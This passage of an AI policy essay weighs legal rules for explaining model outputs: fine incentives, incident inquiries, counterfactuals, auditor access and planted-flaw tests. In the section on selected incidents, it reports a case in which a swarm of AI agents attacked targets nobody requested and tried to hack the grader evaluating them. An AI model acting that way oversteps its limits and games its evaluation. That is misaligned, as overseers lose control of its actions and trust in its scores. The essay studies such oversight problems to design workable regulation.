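Together, the four premises rule out a duty to explain every output through its parameters, but they are a much weaker objection to a duty that covers a few serious cases and accepts experiments in place of a complete explanation.

### How a mandate could reward false explanations

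A company that can't explain an output has two options under a strict mandate. It can admit this and pay the fine for not explaining, $F_0$, or it can file something plausible and pay the fine for a false filing, $F_1$, if the regulator proves that the filing is false. If the probability of that is $p$, a company that cares only about fines will file the plausible account whenever

$$p\,F_1 < F_0$$

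A mandate that copied the fines in the EU's AI Act could give companies an incentive to file false explanations. For providers of general-purpose models, the Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request for information as for giving a misleading reply. For a company with a worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros, that maximum is 300 million. If the mandate treated "we don't know" as a refusal to answer and both fines were set at the maximum, a false explanation would carry a lower expected fine than an honest admission unless the regulator was certain to detect it. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected fine would be 30 million euros. The Act doesn't currently require companies to explain an output through the model's parameters, so a company that truthfully told the AI Office it didn't know would probably not be fined.

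A company can get the explanation it wants without anyone lying. Suppose it would prefer an analysis of its lending model that leaves out the postcode, and 30 percent of defensible analyses do. If it commissions ten independent analyses, it has a 97 percent chance ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) of getting at least one without the postcode, which it can then file.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) favour more interpretability in governance, but in *Interpretability as Alignment* they warn that compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, which they call "explanation theater", could create false confidence in audits. A legislature could reduce the temptation to produce such accounts by setting $F_0$ at zero for a company that admits it found no cause and hands over a log of every analysis it ran, including unfavourable ones. Without the log requirement, "we don't know" would become companies' standard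 reply.

### Seven rules compared

A legislature could pass rules other than a mandate to explain every output. The table compares seven possible rules using the same three questions.

| Rule | Can companies meet it? | Can a regulator check it? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the full trace | Yes | Yes, by rerunning the model | Only as evidence for experts |
| Give a faithful causal account of every output | No | No | Little, for most outputs |
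| Give one for selected incidents | Sometimes | The experiments, yes; the interpretation, only in part | Yes, where outside tests fall short |
| Give counterfactual explanations of decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, for people contesting a decision |
| Disclose how the company used interpretability in testing | Yes | What it reports, mostly; what it omits, hardly | A little |
| Give regulators or auditors access to weights and activations | Yes, at some risk to security | Yes | Yes, if the examiners are skilled |
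| Bar models that nobody can explain from certain uses | Yes, by using other models | Only if the rule names types of model | Yes, where a simple model does as well |

### Full traces and full accounts

Companies could comply with a rule on traces quickly, and cheaply if the regulator let them recompute the numbers rather than store them. At four bytes per token, a 3,000-token file and a 1,000-token answer take 16 kilobytes. A bank that makes 10,000 recommendations a month would need 160 megabytes for the texts, plus 140 gigabytes for each version of a 70-billion-parameter model. Storing just the neuron activations for the answers would take about 50 terabytes a month. An examiner can check the record by running the model on the stored text and confirming that the probabilities are the same, apart from rounding.

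A duty to keep evidence, including the model that made the decision, would not directly benefit the applicant. But it would make several of the other rules workable, because nobody can rerun a decision if the company has deleted the model.

Developers can't give a faithful account of every output. Each attribution graph covers one token, and the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. At an hour per graph, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would need 125 million analysts working eight-hour shifts. Automation could remove most of that labour, but it wouldn't make the accounts faithful or let a regulator check whether they were. Most outputs also do no harm that anyone would want to investigate.

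### Accounts of selected incidents

Under a narrower rule, the regulator would pick a few outputs that did serious harm or look unlawful, and the company would have to investigate them. Air accident investigators publish a probable cause, and sometimes report that they could not determine one. An AI company could likewise report the causes it considered, the interventions it tried, the results, and an estimate of how much remains unexplained.

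Such inquiries would often fail. If they succeeded as often as the published graphs, three in four would yield little insight, and incidents probably involve stranger inputs than the researchers' prompts did. Examiners could repeat the experiments but couldn't confirm that the company had found every cause, so the table rates this rule as mixed on checking.

The case for such a rule is that some incidents are hard to study from outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. To prevent a repeat, officials need to know what led the agents to do this. Rerunning such an event with one detail changed would be slow and possibly dangerous. For now, investigators would probably learn more from the messages and reasoning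 that agents write than from circuits, so a sensible rule would require companies to preserve and analyse these records.

### Counterfactual explanations of decisions

A bank can meet a duty to provide counterfactuals by rerunning its model on altered files. The law would need to define "would have approved", because a language model may approve a file on one run and refuse the same file on the next. It could, for example, require an approval rate above 50 percent. With 1,000 runs, the bank can estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. The regulator can repeat the runs, and an applicant whose income rises can test the answer by applying again.

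The bank could still choose which true counterfactual to send. It might tell the applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. A rule could limit this choice by naming facts that the bank must always test, alone and in combination.

Counterfactuals give the applicant what she needs to contest the refusal, which is the purpose the EU's highest court gave for the right to an explanation. But they don't describe the mechanism, so someone who thinks she has a right to know the procedure the bank "actually applied" may find them insufficient.

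### Disclosure, and how Amodei's position has changed

In April 2025 Amodei preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He wanted companies to learn from one another and the public to see which of them behaved more responsibly. Companies could easily comply by describing work they had already done, or by stating that they had done none.

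It is less certain how much such reports would tell the public. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* supports the idea in principle but warns that disclosure might not be enough to rank companies' efforts, and that standard metrics may be premature. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, expects that any company could game a required risk report if it wanted to. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy it treats as the real one.

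A regulator can check a company's claim that it ran a certain tool on a certain model, because the work leaves records. Omissions are harder to catch. The duty would be more useful if companies had to report how many planted flaws their methods found, how many they missed and how many false alarms they raised.

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early laws might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements". He now considered the risks clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that qualified third parties test models above a threshold of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic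 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and was likely to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. He also outlined five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in Japanese:

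- risk assessments, including when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- tests and audits by the government or licensed third parties
- independent evaluators with access close to that of employees
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successor
- safety and security standards that depend on a model's capabilities

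None of these would require anyone to explain an output, and neither would anything on his list from June. He appears to have changed his mind about binding regulation but not about mandating interpretability. This fits his reasoning in 2025, since an evaluator can record whether a model helped with a cyberattack, but there is no agreed way to score an explanation. Congress may soon consider such proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, will take control of both houses in January.

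### Access for examiners

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. Auditors who can only send queries have to find rare failures largely by trial and error. Those who have the weights can also use gradients to search for inputs that trigger a failure, retrain a copy to see whether it has hidden abilities, and examine activations. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

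Much of this works even if nobody can explain the model. An examiner could use gradients to look for the smallest change in a loan file that turns an approval into a refusal, then run both versions through the model to confirm the result. He wouldn't need to know what any neuron does. An access rule is also easy to check, because the examiner knows whether he has access.

Companies have a serious reason to object to handing over their models' weights, since a stolen copy could do great damage. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on a secure site, under legal duties of confidentiality. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would also follow how a company trains its models, as well as examine the finished ones. He cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the arrangement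 and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Zvi argues that AI companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, a legal duty would add to the access that companies have given voluntarily.

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to design models for inspection, so that examiners can do more with their access. Developers would build models from separate modules with sparse connections and add "audit hooks", which are tamper-proof records linking each decision to the circuits behind it. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers could rely on this evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator uses such circuits to confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms.

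Sengupta and colleagues argue for this design but have not built a language model that uses it. They acknowledge that current tools don't work at the scale of the largest models and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They suggest starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models. OpenAI's experiments with sparse models show how much computing power the approach could require. A tamper-proof log doesn't help if it records the wrong circuit. The proposal is a reasonable research programme, and trial audits would show whether it could support a legal duty.

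### Barring models from certain uses

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by keeping opaque models out of important decisions. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. She also rejects the common belief that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

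Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would oblige anyone who sells an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Her argument is strong for lending, because income, debts and payment history already come as meaningful numbers, the kind of data for which she says simple models do well. She makes no such claim about free text, and a lender could not use a short list of rules to evaluate an applicant's letter about a gap in her employment.

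Whether a regulator could enforce a ban depends on its wording. If the law barred "models that cannot be explained", a company could produce an explanation and claim an exemption, and the regulator would again have to judge whether the explanation was faithful. If the law instead barred language models from making or recommending the final decision on a loan, an inspector could check the bank's software. A court could apply this second version, though it would be cruder and would exclude some useful systems.

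In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists suggests a softer measure for government purchases. Agencies comparing bids would mark a model down if it were poorly understood, but it could still win if it were good enough otherwise. The Federation concedes that agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability, which is currently difficult to define.

### Duties that nobody can perform

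If a legislature passed the universal mandate anyway, courts would have to deal with a duty that no company could perform. The maxim that the law does not compel the impossible guides how courts interpret statutes more than it limits what legislatures can enact, so a court might read "explain" as "explain as far as current methods allow". Legislatures often write such a condition themselves, as South Korea did by limiting its duty to what is technically feasible.

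A duty attached to an optional activity isn't strictly impossible to meet, because the company can stop the activity. A lender that must give accurate reasons for each refusal, and can't do so with one model, can comply by using another. Amodei described this effect in 2025, when he wrote that the models' opacity was a legal obstacle to using them in mortgage assessments. A duty to explain every output faithfully would likewise amount to a ban on language models. A legislature may want such a ban, but it should then debate it openly.

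American courts have also struck down agency requirements that depended on technology that did not yet exist. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required fuel refiners to use 8.65 million gallons of biofuel made from plant fibre in 2012, although almost none had been produced commercially. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court threw out the figure because the agency had deliberately set it high to encourage growth. The court especially objected that refiners would be penalized for the fuel producers' failures. A bank that rents a language model is in a similar position because it can't do the research that would make the model explainable, so any duty to provide parameter-level explanations would make more sense for the developer.

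In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described the danger of laws that require the impossible. Officials must either punish people for something they couldn't avoid or ignore the violation, and ignoring it teaches everyone to take the law less seriously. An impossible rule for AI companies carries a further risk, because an official who could fine any of them at any time could single out one he dislikes.

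### A mandate with a future date

Supporters of a mandate can reply that companies have little reason to solve a problem until a law requires it. Legislatures have sometimes set a standard that nobody could yet meet and given industry a few years to comply, which lawyers call technology forcing. The best-known case is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by the 1976 model year. No carmaker at the time had a system ready for mass production that could meet these limits.

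The law worked, but later than planned. After a court challenge, the EPA granted a one-year delay but set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975. Congress then postponed the final limits again. Carmakers largely met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by about 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, and new cars didn't have to meet the original one until the 1990s.

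This history supports the idea that a deadline can speed up engineering. But regulators could measure compliance before anyone knew how to comply. A technician drove the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, collected the exhaust in bags and calculated the grams of each pollutant per mile. A carmaker with a bad converter could not argue that the result was open to interpretation.

Even so, Volkswagen cheated by selling diesel cars in the United States, from the 2009 model year, with software that detected the official test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and measured up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides from one car. They could do so because measuring exhaust doesn't require the manufacturer's help. Nobody has a similar instrument for measuring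 how faithful an explanation is, so a deadline would push companies to give whatever explanations the regulator accepted.

A legislature could instead set a deadline for meeting a measurable standard. An independent body might plant a different flaw in each of 20 models, such as a hidden reliance on postcodes, and ask the company to find them using its own methods. If passing required 16 correct findings, a method that finds half of all flaws would pass less than 1 percent of the time, and one that finds 80 percent would pass 63 percent of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would raise those rates to 6 and 91 percent. The body would have to include models with no planted flaw and count false alarms, or a company could pass by reporting every flaw it could think of.

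Flaws that examiners plant in a model may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, and a company could tune its methods to the kinds of flaw it expected, much as Volkswagen set up its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. The examiners could change the flaws every year and include some that had been found in real products. A company that passed would have shown that it can find certain problems in its models. This is less than explaining every output, but a regulator could verify it.
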